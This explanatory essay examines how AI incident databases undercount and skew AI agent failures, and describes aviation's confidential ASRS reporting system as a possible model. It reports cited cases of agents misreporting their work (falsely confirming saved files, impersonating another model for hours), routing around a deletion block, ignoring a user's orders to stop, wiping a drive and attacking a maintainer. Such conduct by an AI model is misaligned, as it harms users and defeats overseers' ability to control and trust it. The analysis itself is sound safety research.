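# Near-miss reporting for AI agents: could it correct the biased record of their failures?

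## Why does the public record not show how often AI agents fail?

Near-miss reporting collects accounts of events that could have caused harm but did not, so that an industry can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. In American aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers send these accounts confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and other industries where mistakes can kill people run similar schemes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI. Outsiders learn about the failures of AI agents from news stories, social media posts and whatever companies choose to publish.

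The public record of AI agent failures is sizable, and some of it is alarming, but it cannot yield a failure rate. Collecting more reports of the same kind would not change that, because calculating a rate also requires the number of tasks agents attempted, which failure reports do not provide. Most failures presumably never reach a database, and those that do are not a fair sample.

### A folder, a command and a confirmation prompt

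An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a shell (where programmers type commands to the computer), a browser or a database. A chatbot counts as an agent if it logs in and cancels an order itself rather than only explaining how. Definitions differ on how much independence an agent must have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) requires only that the system accomplish tasks "by autonomously interacting with the world". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance, requires it to act "with limited or no human oversight". An agent that stops to ask before each risky step might barely meet this stricter definition, which is awkward because those stops are one of the places where near misses happen.

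An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour led to harm. A near miss is an event that could have led to harm, but a safeguard, a person or chance prevented the harm.

Suppose a developer whose laptop is nearly full asks a coding agent to clear out temporary files. The agent picks a folder whose name suggests a cache and prepares a command to delete it. The folder also holds the only copy of a client's photographs. Her tool asks for confirmation before any deletion, so she sees the path and refuses, and nothing is lost. She moves the photographs somewhere safer and perhaps mentions it to a colleague.

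A similar mistake has already happened without the prompt. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how Antigravity, a Google coding agent, misread an instruction to clear the cache and wiped a user's entire D: drive without asking, including years of photographs and client work. The mistake is much the same in both cases, but only the one without the prompt left a public trace.

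Exposure is the amount of activity in which an event could have happened, and it is the denominator of any rate. For an airline it might be flights. For the developer's agent it could be sessions, tool calls, or deletion commands, and the choice changes the rate. If an agent deletes something in one session out of twenty, then one bad deletion per 10,000 sessions is also one bad deletion per 500 sessions in which it deletes anything. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful to someone deciding whether to let the agent delete files.

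### Three numbers behind every count

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of AI incidents mixes up three things: how readily people report, how widely people use the systems, and how often the systems cause harm per unit of use. Written as a product:

**expected reports = exposure × event rate × reporting probability**

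The event rate is the number of events, reported or not, divided by the exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that an event enters the record. "Expected" means the statistical average, around which the actual count will vary.

An invented example shows what the product can hide. Two agents, A and B, run for the same year.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions (exposure) | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
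| Near misses that happened | 100 | 60 |
| True rate per 10,000 sessions | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that a near miss reaches the record | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 |
| Reports in the record | 20 | 3 |
| Reports per 10,000 sessions | 0.2 | 0.15 |

Perhaps A's users are hobbyists who post freely about near misses, while B's are banks that report fewer of theirs. Judged by the number of reports alone, A looks worse by nearly seven to one. Dividing reports by sessions still makes A look worse, by 0.2 to 0.15. Correcting for the reporting probabilities but not for sessions gives 100 near misses for A and 60 for B, so A looks worse again. Correcting for both shows that B has near misses three times as often as A.

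So estimating the event rate from a count of reports also requires the exposure and the reporting probability. Knowing one of them helps, but even the ranking could still be wrong. Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. If B's expected count is three, the actual count will be between one and six in roughly nine years out of ten, so a doubling from one year to the next would mean very little.

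Mengesha and colleagues propose, roughly, giving up on measuring the level of failures and watching only the trend. If the probability that a failure is reported stays the same between two years, it cancels when the later count is divided by the earlier one, leaving only exposure and the event rate. That is a strong assumption for agents, because users who read a widely shared story about a deleted database learn what to look for and have a reason to post when they find it. Exposure will change too. Trout and colleagues put the growth of company spending on frontier AI at over 300% in 2025, and although spending is not the same as sessions, it would be unsafe to assume that the number of sessions stayed constant.

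An example from Mengesha and colleagues, about chatbots rather than agents, shows how accounting for exposure can reverse the conclusion drawn from a count of failures. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support. Extrapolating from OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to other chatbots, they estimated 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But they also estimated that all conversations in which users sought this support rose from about 4 million to about 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from around 60% to around 33%.

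These estimates depend heavily on one company's figures about its own product, and the team's model gave the reading "more use, less harm per use" a probability of only 58.6%. Still, the press had picked up far fewer cases. After removing duplicates and general trend stories, the team found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 in a news-based monitor. The two counts are not directly comparable, since newspapers tend to report deaths or lawsuits, while the estimates include any bad reply. But nobody could have inferred from three news cases that there were millions of bad replies, or that their share was falling.

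Some types of failure are also more likely to be reported than others, which distorts the record in a way that exposure data cannot correct. In the invented example of agent A, 40 of the 100 near misses might be destructive commands that someone stopped at a prompt, and the other 60 false claims of finished work that someone checked in time. A stopped command makes a more interesting screenshot than a false claim, so 18 of the 40 might reach the record, but only 2 of the 60. That is still 20 reports, or one in five near misses, as before. But destructive commands account for 90% of the reports and only 40% of the near misses.

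An engineer who set priorities by that record would improve the confirmation prompts and leave the larger problem alone. To correct her priorities, she would need to know how likely each type of near miss is to be reported. Session counts would not help, because all 100 near misses arose in the same million sessions, and dividing by sessions would not change the ratio between the types.

Two reports of false completion are enough to prove that the failure exists, and a detailed report may explain how it happens. A badly skewed record can therefore be decent evidence of what causes failures but useless for estimating how often they occur.

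### Where failures drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe the stages an AI failure must pass through to enter a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and pass that record to someone who reports it. Someone running a database then has to pick up the report and decide that it fits the database's criteria. The chance that an event is included is the product of its chances of passing each stage. If half of the events reaching each of the six stages got through (an invented figure, and probably too high for near misses), one event in 64 would enter the database.

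The public record omits failures that escape **detection**. Automated monitoring catches some of these but leaves large gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Agents are also harder to check because they write the account of what they did, and that account can be false. In one case gathered by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, a coding agent claimed to have saved files to disk when it held them only in its context window, the text a model can keep in view. The user asked it twice to verify, and it confirmed both times. The data was lost when the tool compressed the context. In another case, a user asked an agent to start a second model. The agent failed to do so and pretended to be that model for seven hours before admitting it.

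Those cases came to light because a user lost something or the agent eventually disclosed what it had done. When neither happens, there is nothing to report. Near misses are therefore less likely to be reported, since by definition they cause no loss. Some are never noticed at all. For example, a network error might happen to block a destructive command without anyone knowing that the agent had prepared it.

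**Attribution to AI** removes failures in which the agent was one cause among several. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-support agent that normally looks up a person's order history before giving advice. Sometimes a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a program may make, blocks the lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead. The engineers on duty might well file this as a capacity problem rather than an agent failure. A simpler version of the problem arises when agents work under a user's own login, because the system's records can show the agent's actions as the user's. If an agent deletes a database table, for example, a colleague may be blamed.

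Even when someone suspects the agent, the evidence may be gone or out of reach. The most useful evidence for an investigator includes the agent's browser history and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Ezell and colleagues observe that public databases usually lack both, because submission is voluntary and the material is sensitive. This also makes the record less useful for finding causes, since even a reported case may lack the details that would explain it.

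Failures inside companies stay out of the public record for lack of **disclosure**. A developer who sees an agent damage her employer's private code cannot post the transcript, and her employer has little to gain from posting it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how rarely companies volunteer this kind of information. It matched AI incidents from public databases against companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after the event, fewer than 2% were reported by the companies that had built or deployed the systems.

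Securities law requires companies to disclose what would matter to an investor, and most agent failures would not, so that figure does not measure how often companies disclose failures to anyone. It does suggest that most disclosures came from outsiders such as journalists, victims and litigants. A near miss has no victim to complain, sue or contact a newspaper, so nearly all near misses go undisclosed unless the people who saw them have some reason to speak.

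**Capture** removes failures that people disclosed in places the databases don't cover. Anyone can read about a failure that a programmer describes in a bug report or on a hobbyist forum, but a database compiled from newspapers will miss it. Mengesha and colleagues rate an event as most likely to be captured when it is acute, dramatic, new, plainly the fault of AI, and happens to a well-resourced English speaker. They rate harm that is slow, diffuse and hard to attribute to anyone as least likely. If an agent deletes a production database in an afternoon, the failure has a fair chance of being recorded. An agent that miscodes one invoice in fifty for a year may well cost more, but its errors have almost no chance of being recorded.

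### Three collections built from the news

How strong the last filter is depends on how the databases work, and the three best-known ones work rather differently.

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. Anyone can submit a source, usually a news article, and a human editor decides whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors seem to submit articles they happen to read rather than search for cases. Submissions came from an even narrower group as of May 2024, when four named individuals had submitted about half of the 657 incidents then in the database, and *The Guardian*, *The Verge* and *The New York Times* had supplied more reports than any other outlets (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Advancing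 Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*).

One of those four, Daniel Atherton, also co-wrote the database's rules, the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The version of 1 October 2026 defines incidents broadly enough to include near harm as well as harm, and allegations as well as established facts. A near harm requires a chain of events that could readily have caused harm and an outside factor that broke the chain. For example, it is a near harm if a robot thrashes about until a worker cuts the power. It usually isn't one if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard working as designed is not an outside factor.

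The case of the developer and her photographs is ambiguous. The confirmation prompt is a built-in safeguard. The "no" came from a person, which sounds like an outside factor, but Atherton and McGregor's definition of an AI system can include interfaces and human operators. An editor could argue it either way and would probably leave it out. The rule is sensible, since a database that logged every refused command would be overwhelmed. But it means that working safeguards tend to keep events off the record, along with the information that the agent needed stopping.

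The OECD runs an AI incident monitor that is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. The monitor takes the events with AI tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model removes those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The models then classify the individual articles as well, and the majority label is used. This leaves around 10 incidents or hazards a day by one OECD figure and 30 by another. The monitor collects articles on an event for four days. Later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, so a story that keeps producing lawsuits and commentary can enter the record several times.

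The monitor nominally covers near misses through its hazard category, which the OECD defines as events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents there. They also found that the filters let in trend pieces and accounts of weaknesses that someone might exploit one day, so the hazard count is not a count of near misses. A hazard also has to make the news before the monitor can include it. The OECD says its cases are probably a subset of those that occur, and it is developing a way for people to submit cases directly. It also notes on the monitor's site that incidents seem to be attracting more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Because that share depends on how much AI news is published, a burst of product launches would lower it and make AI look safer.

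AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) takes cases from anyone and reviews them before publication. Submission is voluntary and brings no reward, as Agarwal and Nene also note of the AI Incident Database. Because AIAAIC also covers controversies, many of its entries do not involve a system misbehaving. One from 2024 concerns Adobe's use of a competitor's images to train its own image generator. The cases are also concentrated in the United States, which accounted for 46.9% of them in May 2024. For near misses, AIAAIC's definition of an incident matters more than these other limitations. It includes events that only potentially cause harm, but Sidhu and colleagues quote its requirement that an event "becomes public". A near miss that stays inside a company therefore does not count as an incident.

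Pooling the three collections raises the count of incidents but leaves the probability that a failure gets reported unknown. Allmendinger and colleagues pooled them, screened out hazards and merged duplicates, and arrived at 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the two databases with human editors and the other 6,129 from the OECD monitor alone. The total is a decent lower bound on what has gone wrong, which is how Mengesha and colleagues recommend using such databases. But the collections draw on overlapping news sources and mostly miss the same failures.

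### Failures that people post on X

Newspapers tend to report failures that have a victim, so another approach is to look where users complain. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, did this for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's developers or users want. They also included "scheming-related" behaviour that might be a precursor to scheming, such as ignoring a direct instruction.

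They searched X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post qualified if it mentioned AI, contained either a word associated with scheming or an expression of shock or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The last condition was meant to secure evidence, since most such images would be screenshots of what the system had written or done. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep doubtful cases, cut these to 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the strength of the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, with instructions to be conservative and to attribute unclear cases to mundane error. Of these posts, 895 scored 5 or more. The team merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

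To test the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts. They agreed with each other at 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and the model agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77. That is respectable, but 52 posts is a small test for a pipeline that handled millions. The threshold matters more, because 516 of the 698 incidents got the lowest passing score, which the rubric reserves for partial evidence, minor behaviour, or reports with some doubt about their credibility. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In that incident, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and when the volunteer who maintains it said no, the agent published a blog post attacking him by name.

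Much of the collection resembles aviation's near misses more closely than anything in the news databases does. Most of the harms were minor or easy to reverse, because agents now work mostly on code and data, where backups exist. In one case, a block stopped an agent from deleting files, so it looked for another way to delete them. In another, an agent with access to someone's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the owner repeatedly told it to stop. The AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents the team found, which is perhaps the most direct evidence available of how much the public record misses.

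The team's main finding is that the incidents it counted rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same months, posts that passed the first screening increased 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction increased 1.3-fold. A general increase in complaints about AI therefore does not explain the rise in incidents, but this leaves open whether agents came to misbehave more often.

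The rise might reflect a higher event rate, but growth in use and reporting could explain nearly all of it. If people ran three times as many agent sessions in the last month as in the first, and each user who saw something odd became 1.6 times as likely to post a screenshot, reports would rise 4.8 times with no change in the event rate. These multipliers are hypothetical, and nobody has the real ones, but they are not outlandish. The five months saw the launch of OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents, and several new models built for agent work. Complaints about AI in general are a poor proxy for either multiplier, since most people who complain about AI on X are not running an agent. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider adoption, heavier use and changed reporting habits as possible explanations, alongside a change in the models' propensities, and say that their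 method cannot tell these apart.

The 698 also leave out mundane errors by design. The scoring model was instructed to mark them down, so an agent that simply bungles a task does not appear, however much damage it does. That is the right choice for studying scheming, but it removes what may be most of the failures that someone studying how agents fail would need to see. The search terms also bias the remaining cases towards events that shocked somebody.

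The researchers explicitly acknowledge under-reporting, and their reasons closely match the filters. Many users who encounter odd behaviour never post about it. Confidentiality may prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts, and less technical users may not realise that what they saw was noteworthy. The remaining reports lean towards dramatic behaviour seen by technically literate people who use X and are free to talk about it. The researchers write that estimating how prone a model is to scheme would require knowing how many interactions gave it the opportunity and passed without incident, which posts on X cannot show. They think the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, but that nobody can determine by how much without the monitoring data that AI developers keep private.

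## How does aviation's confidential reporting system work?

The United States set up its aviation reporting system after a crash that followed a similar near miss. On 1 December 1974, in cloud and high winds, a controller told the crew of TWA Flight 514 that they were "cleared for the approach" to Dulles airport, near Washington. The captain seems to have believed that a controller with radar would say this only if it was safe to descend at once, so he began descending to 1,800 feet. That altitude was safe only beyond a navigation point called Round Hill, which the aircraft had not reached. Turbulence and the first officer's flying probably took the aircraft a little lower, and it hit a mountain at about 1,675 feet. All 92 people aboard died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents,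 concluded that neither the pilot nor the controller had understood what the other was thinking (NTSB, 1975).

About six weeks earlier, another airliner, cleared in the same words for the same runway, had also descended to 1,800 feet before Round Hill. It missed the mountain and landed. The Board did not name the airline, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a slide deck with data to the end of 2023, identifies it as United. United learned of the event through its anonymous safety programme and sent its own pilots a notice, but the warning did not reach TWA.

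A national system might have saved the flight, but the NTSB also found that the US Air Force and TWA itself had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control, that pilots could misread the phrase. FAA witnesses still testified that they had known of no potential misunderstanding. A report from ASRS, like those earlier warnings, can reach the right organisation without changing anything.

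### Why the FAA gave the reports to NASA

The FAA opened its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), if anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would discipline nobody involved, except in cases of accident, crime, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the form went to an FAA office in Washington, and reporters who wanted to stay unnamed had to tick a box asking for anonymity "to the extent permitted by law".

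The FAA's 1975 reporting programme in effect asked pilots to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, and most aviation organisations opposed it. Pilots had reason to hesitate because of how the FAA had handled earlier reports. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an FAA programme for reporting near collisions in the air, which ran from 1968 to 1971. After about a year the FAA withdrew the immunity it had offered, the number of reports collapsed, and the FAA abandoned the programme. Pilots and others who had contributed to the FAA's work on near collisions also believed that it had manipulated their data or left some out.

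The FAA's remedy was to have reports sent to NASA instead, starting on 15 April 1976. NASA did research on human error in flying and had no power to fine or ground anyone. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

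Reports rose about tenfold, according to Eisenbraun, who relies on testimony to Congress. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) kept the five-day limit and the waiver for everyone involved, so better immunity can't explain much of the rise. This is fairly good evidence that who received the reports mattered. But two other changes could also have increased reporting. Anonymity became automatic, whereas reporters previously had to tick a box for it. And the organisations that had opposed the first programme agreed to recommend the second to their members after the FAA promised to keep airlines' names and aircraft models out of the data.

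### One report, from form to database

Suppose a first officer enters the wrong altitude in the autopilot, and the aircraft descends 400 feet too low before the captain notices and levels off. Nobody is hurt, and no other aircraft is near. In aviation, this is called an incident, meaning an event that stops short of an accident.

That evening she spends about half an hour writing a report. The form has an identity strip for her name and contact details, and space for her account. The 1976 version already included questions about how the crew discovered the problem, why the reporter thought it had happened and how to prevent it from happening again.

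Reporters can file directly with NASA, online or by post, but most reports now come through airlines. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about the reporting forms, NASA expected up to about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, including 107,100 forwarded by airlines from their own reporting programmes and only 240 on paper. NASA presents forwarding as a way to spare people from filing twice, but it also means that employers receive about 85% of reports before NASA does. The arrangement still keeps the regulator at a distance, but most reporters no longer use NASA as an alternative to telling their company.

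NASA first checks each report for crimes and accidents, which the promise of confidentiality does not cover. It sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the NTSB, and copies both to the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached.

Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, then screen each remaining report within five working days. They categorise it, decide how much further work it deserves and check for hazards that call for an immediate alert. If the captain has also reported the descent, they combine the two reports into one database record.

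NASA keeps a broad categorisation of every report, but only some go on to full analysis and the public database, and its briefing doesn't give the percentage. Analysts probably have to be selective, given the budget. NASA puts the labour cost of processing ASRS reports at $2.84 million a year. At $60 an hour, the rate it uses to value a pilot's time, that pays for about 22 minutes per report to cover both screenings, any telephone calls, coding and checking.

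If the first officer's account is unclear, an analyst may call her. The call may reveal why she entered the wrong number, which a form can easily miss. In 1979 analysts wanted to call back about 16% of reporters and reached roughly 70% of those they tried. NASA has to know whom to call, so ASRS is confidential rather than anonymous, at least for the first few days.

Reynard, ASRS's former director, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that analysts may not contact other people to verify or refute a report, and that the system has no resources to investigate anyway. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* gives the same caution to anyone who uses the records. Each report is therefore one person's account, even after an analyst has carefully coded it.

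NASA then stamps the identity strip with the date and returns it to her as proof that she filed a report. It keeps no copy of the strip and deletes anything else that might identify her or her airline, so it can no longer tell who wrote the report.

An analyst codes a report by attaching standard labels, so that researchers can later find, for example, every altitude error during descent. Reynard describes labels for the factors that contributed to the event and for "recovery", the reasons it did not become an accident. Here, the captain's glance at the altimeter would count as recovery. A final reviewer checks the coding, the record goes into the database, and NASA destroys the original report.

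The main reason to collect near misses this way is to learn what causes accidents. Accidents are rare, the pilots have often died, and a survivor who admits a mistake may face ruinous legal claims. After a near miss, the pilot can describe what she was thinking. Reynard, writing after the system had run for about nineteen years, found admissions of human error in more than 70% of its reports.

### What the immunity covers

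The first officer has probably also broken a rule by descending below her assigned altitude. Reynard distinguishes two protections for her. The first, "use immunity", has been a federal regulation since 1979 and bars the FAA from using her report, or anything derived from it, to take action against her. The second, "transactional immunity", protects her from a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else, such as a controller who saw the descent on radar.

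The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms of the second protection. The FAA may still find that she committed a violation. It will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of her certificate if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an action that revealed a lack of qualification or competence.
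3. No FAA enforcement action has found her in violation of the rules in the five years before the event.
4. She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have done.

She needs the strip to meet the fourth condition, because the FAA cannot look her up in NASA's files. The third condition makes the waiver hard to use repeatedly. If the FAA records a violation this year, it could suspend her certificate for a similar slip next year, even if she reports it.

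The waiver protects individuals. The FAA refers to "the person" and the report that "he or she" sent, and NASA states that reports come from individuals, not businesses. The FAA's circular doesn't expressly exclude airlines, but nothing in it gives an airline a waiver because one of its pilots filed a report. It also doesn't stop the airline from disciplining that pilot. This focus on individuals limits how directly the model could transfer to AI agents, since companies hold most of the evidence about them.

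The terms used to be much wider, as the changes since 1975 show.

| | FAA programme, 1975 | NASA system, 1976 | After July 1979 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who escapes a penalty | Everyone involved | Everyone involved | The reporter | The reporter |
| Deadline for the report | 5 days | 5 days, or 15 if the reporter gave notice within 5 | 10 days | 10 days, which can run from when the reporter became aware |
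| Effect of earlier violations | None | None | Any since the programme began rules out the waiver | Any in the past five years rules out the waiver |
| How the FAA learns of a report | It receives the report | It asks NASA within 45 days | The reporter shows the strip | The reporter shows the strip |

In March 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the waiver while keeping the reports confidential. According to Eisenbraun, Bond told Congress that the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA completed 324 in the same period. He complained that at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation.

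Defenders of the waiver disputed how much damage it had done. John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee overseeing the FAA, calculated that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not query NASA within the 45 days. ASRS's managers went through roughly 3,300 FAA queries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association also said that nobody would now send in details and then have the FAA "build a case against him", although Bond's plan would still have barred the FAA from seeing or using the reports.

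The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1979) set out the compromise, which kept a waiver but limited it to the person who filed the report. Filers with any violation since 1975 were ineligible. The FAA had shortened this period to five years by its next circular, which its *Advisory Circular 00-46D* dates to February 1985.

Reports kept coming in after the FAA narrowed its waiver of penalties. NASA had received over 17,000 by mid-1979, and Reynard counted more than 297,000 about sixteen years later. He thought the wider waiver would eventually have led the FAA to end both the waiver and the reporting system. He also thought a reporting system could conceivably start without a waiver of penalties, but never without a promise that nobody will use the reports against the people who wrote them.

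Once a colleague's report no longer protected the rest of the crew, each member had a reason to write one. As Eisenbraun foresaw, a single event could then produce several reports. Analysts merge these in the database, but NASA still counts them separately in its intake totals.

### How many reports, and what they lead to

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 8,800 a month, compared with about 400 a month when the system began. That brought the total to 2,068,784. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an anniversary issue of the system's monthly newsletter. NASA writes there that it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though its own table for February 2026 shows 8,846.

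Airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 of those February reports, and controllers filed 266, or 3%. In the late 1970s, controllers filed 44.5% of reports. Controllers now have a separate FAA programme with its own terms, which probably explains most of the drop. The drop is not good evidence that controllers make fewer errors.

Most individual reports lead to no traceable action. They go into a database that researchers and the FAA can search, and the newsletter *Callback*, which gets over 1.5 million reads a year, publishes excerpts from some of them. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA can also send an alert message. It had issued 7,436 of these by the end of 2023 and over 8,150 by April 2026, or about one for every 280 reports. Urgent messages go out as alert bulletins and the rest as "For Your Information" notices.

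NASA sends a de-identified alert to whoever can fix the problem, usually an airport, a manufacturer or an office of the FAA. NASA cannot order a repair, so the recipient decides what to do.

One early case looks a lot like TWA 514, in which the same misunderstanding killed 92 people near Dulles. Eisenbraun tells of a pilot who approached Las Vegas over mountains on a moonless night. Controllers cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet at his own discretion and later gave him a new heading. He became uneasy about the ground below and asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before they told him it was 4,800 feet. After landing, he learned that he had been responsible for staying clear of terrain. His was the second report of its kind. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedures at Las Vegas.

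Recent examples are more routine. In 2023 NASA relayed a concern about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards but that the markings could be hard to see in bad weather. It said it would repaint and enlarge the X on a closed piece of pavement, and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the pavement for a taxiway. The same year an FAA office confirmed that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, and said it expected to correct them by 5 October.

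These are promises made in reply to an alert, and NASA chose them for its briefing as examples of success. NASA does not report in the briefing how many alerts led to a change. In another example, about instructions to crews on the ground at Charlotte airport, the airport already knew about the problem.

### Has it prevented accidents?

The volume of reports is well documented, and so are some of the repairs. The evidence that reports stay confidential is nearly as strong. The FAA stated in 2021 that no breach had occurred under NASA's management. The FAA is one of the system's sponsors, and its statement could not account for leaks that nobody noticed. But NASA returns the identity strips, so it holds few names to leak, and people would presumably have stopped filing if their colleagues had started losing their licences because of reports.

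The claim that ASRS has reduced accidents is an inference. Reynard conceded that "it is impossible to document a non-event", but he thought it reasonable to assert that the system had saved lives. In its anniversary newsletter, NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

ASRS's influence on rules and training is easier to argue for but still hard to measure. NASA credits ASRS with considerable input to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential talk and tasks at critical stages of a flight. NASA also says ASRS played a key part in crew resource management, the training that teaches crews to share information and challenge each other's mistakes. In both cases, NASA is assessing its own contribution. The FAA's regional directors were much more critical in 1979, when, according to Bond, they agreed unanimously that ASRS had given them no significant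 data they did not already have. They were hardly neutral either, since Bond was trying to cut back the system's immunity at the time. That year, NASA's advisory subcommittee, which supported ASRS, found that it had proven safety benefits but had not yet significantly changed how the aviation system was organised.

Even for crashes like that of TWA 514, nobody can isolate the effect of the reports. The same accident prompted calls for cockpit systems that warn of approaching terrain and for changes in how controllers and pilots communicate. The FAA also moved to install an automatic warning on controllers' radar for aircraft that strayed from their altitude. If fewer airliners have flown into mountains since, the reports and each of these measures may have contributed, and accident statistics alone cannot show how much each did.

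## Can voluntary reports show how often near misses happen?

Aviation has good figures for exposure, which people studying AI agents lack. Governments count departures and flight hours, and safety analysts routinely use these counts to calculate accident rates. But dividing NASA's count of reports by the number of flights would not give a near-miss rate, because nobody knows what share of near misses people report. Both agencies behind ASRS warn against inferences of this kind.

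The FAA advises that ASRS information "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends", because some people in aviation have never heard of ASRS and motives for reporting differ considerably between groups. People are also more likely to report events they consider serious. Some report mainly to reduce the blame for a violation, though the FAA thinks this is becoming less common.

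NASA attaches a similar warning to the data it sends out. In its *Controller Reports* (2024), a set of 50 reports from air traffic controllers, the warning uses the example of altitude deviations, in which an aircraft strays from its assigned altitude. NASA receives several thousand reports of these a year, and it writes that they may be over half of all the deviations or just a small fraction. A total of 5,000 reports would mean 10,000 deviations if people report half of them, but 100,000 if they report one in twenty. The number of deviations per flight would be uncertain by the same factor of ten.

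Counts of records in the public database are also affected by selection, because NASA's analysts choose which reports to include. According to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the data, less than 20% of submitted reports get into it.

### What 34,404 overshoots can prove

NASA claims that reports give the minimum number of times an event happened. NASA (1996) illustrated this with altitude overshoots, in which an aircraft climbs or descends past the altitude where it should have levelled off. ASRS recorded 34,404 overshoots from January 1988 to December 1994, or about 13 a day, so at least that many happened. The figure counts events rather than reports, because several reports can describe the same event. For example, the 32,272 reports that NASA received in 1994 described 26,413 separate incidents.

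NASA calls this lower bound definitive, which is slightly too strong because the system does not verify its reports. But mistaken or invented reports would have to be very common to change the total of 34,404 much. The total is enough to show that overshoots are a real problem, and NASA argues that this is often all decision makers need to know.

A minimum count isn't enough for a comparison. If one region had at least 100 near collisions and another had at least 50, the second could still have had more. NASA makes the same point about two areas where pilots differ in how well they know ASRS. A minimum count can't show that a repair worked either, since pilots may stop reporting a hazard once they hear about the repair.

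NASA could identify two distortions in the 1996 statistics. Pilots filed about 96% of the reports and controllers about 3%, so the database held far more pilot errors than controller errors. It also held a disproportionate number of altitude and course deviations, because computers at the FAA's control centres were very good at detecting the ones that brought aircraft too close together. The waiver of penalties probably explains the connection, since a pilot who knows that a computer has detected his mistake has more reason to want proof that he reported it.

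Watching only the trend would avoid these problems if reporting habits stayed constant, but in aviation they have not. *Aviation Safety* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an example. In 2006, pilots in Kentucky tried to take off from the wrong runway, which was too short for their aircraft, and the crash was fatal. Reports to ASRS about wrong runways then spiked. A few more pilots than usual may have lined up on the wrong runway that year, but the director of ASRS cited the spike as an example of how volatile reporting is.

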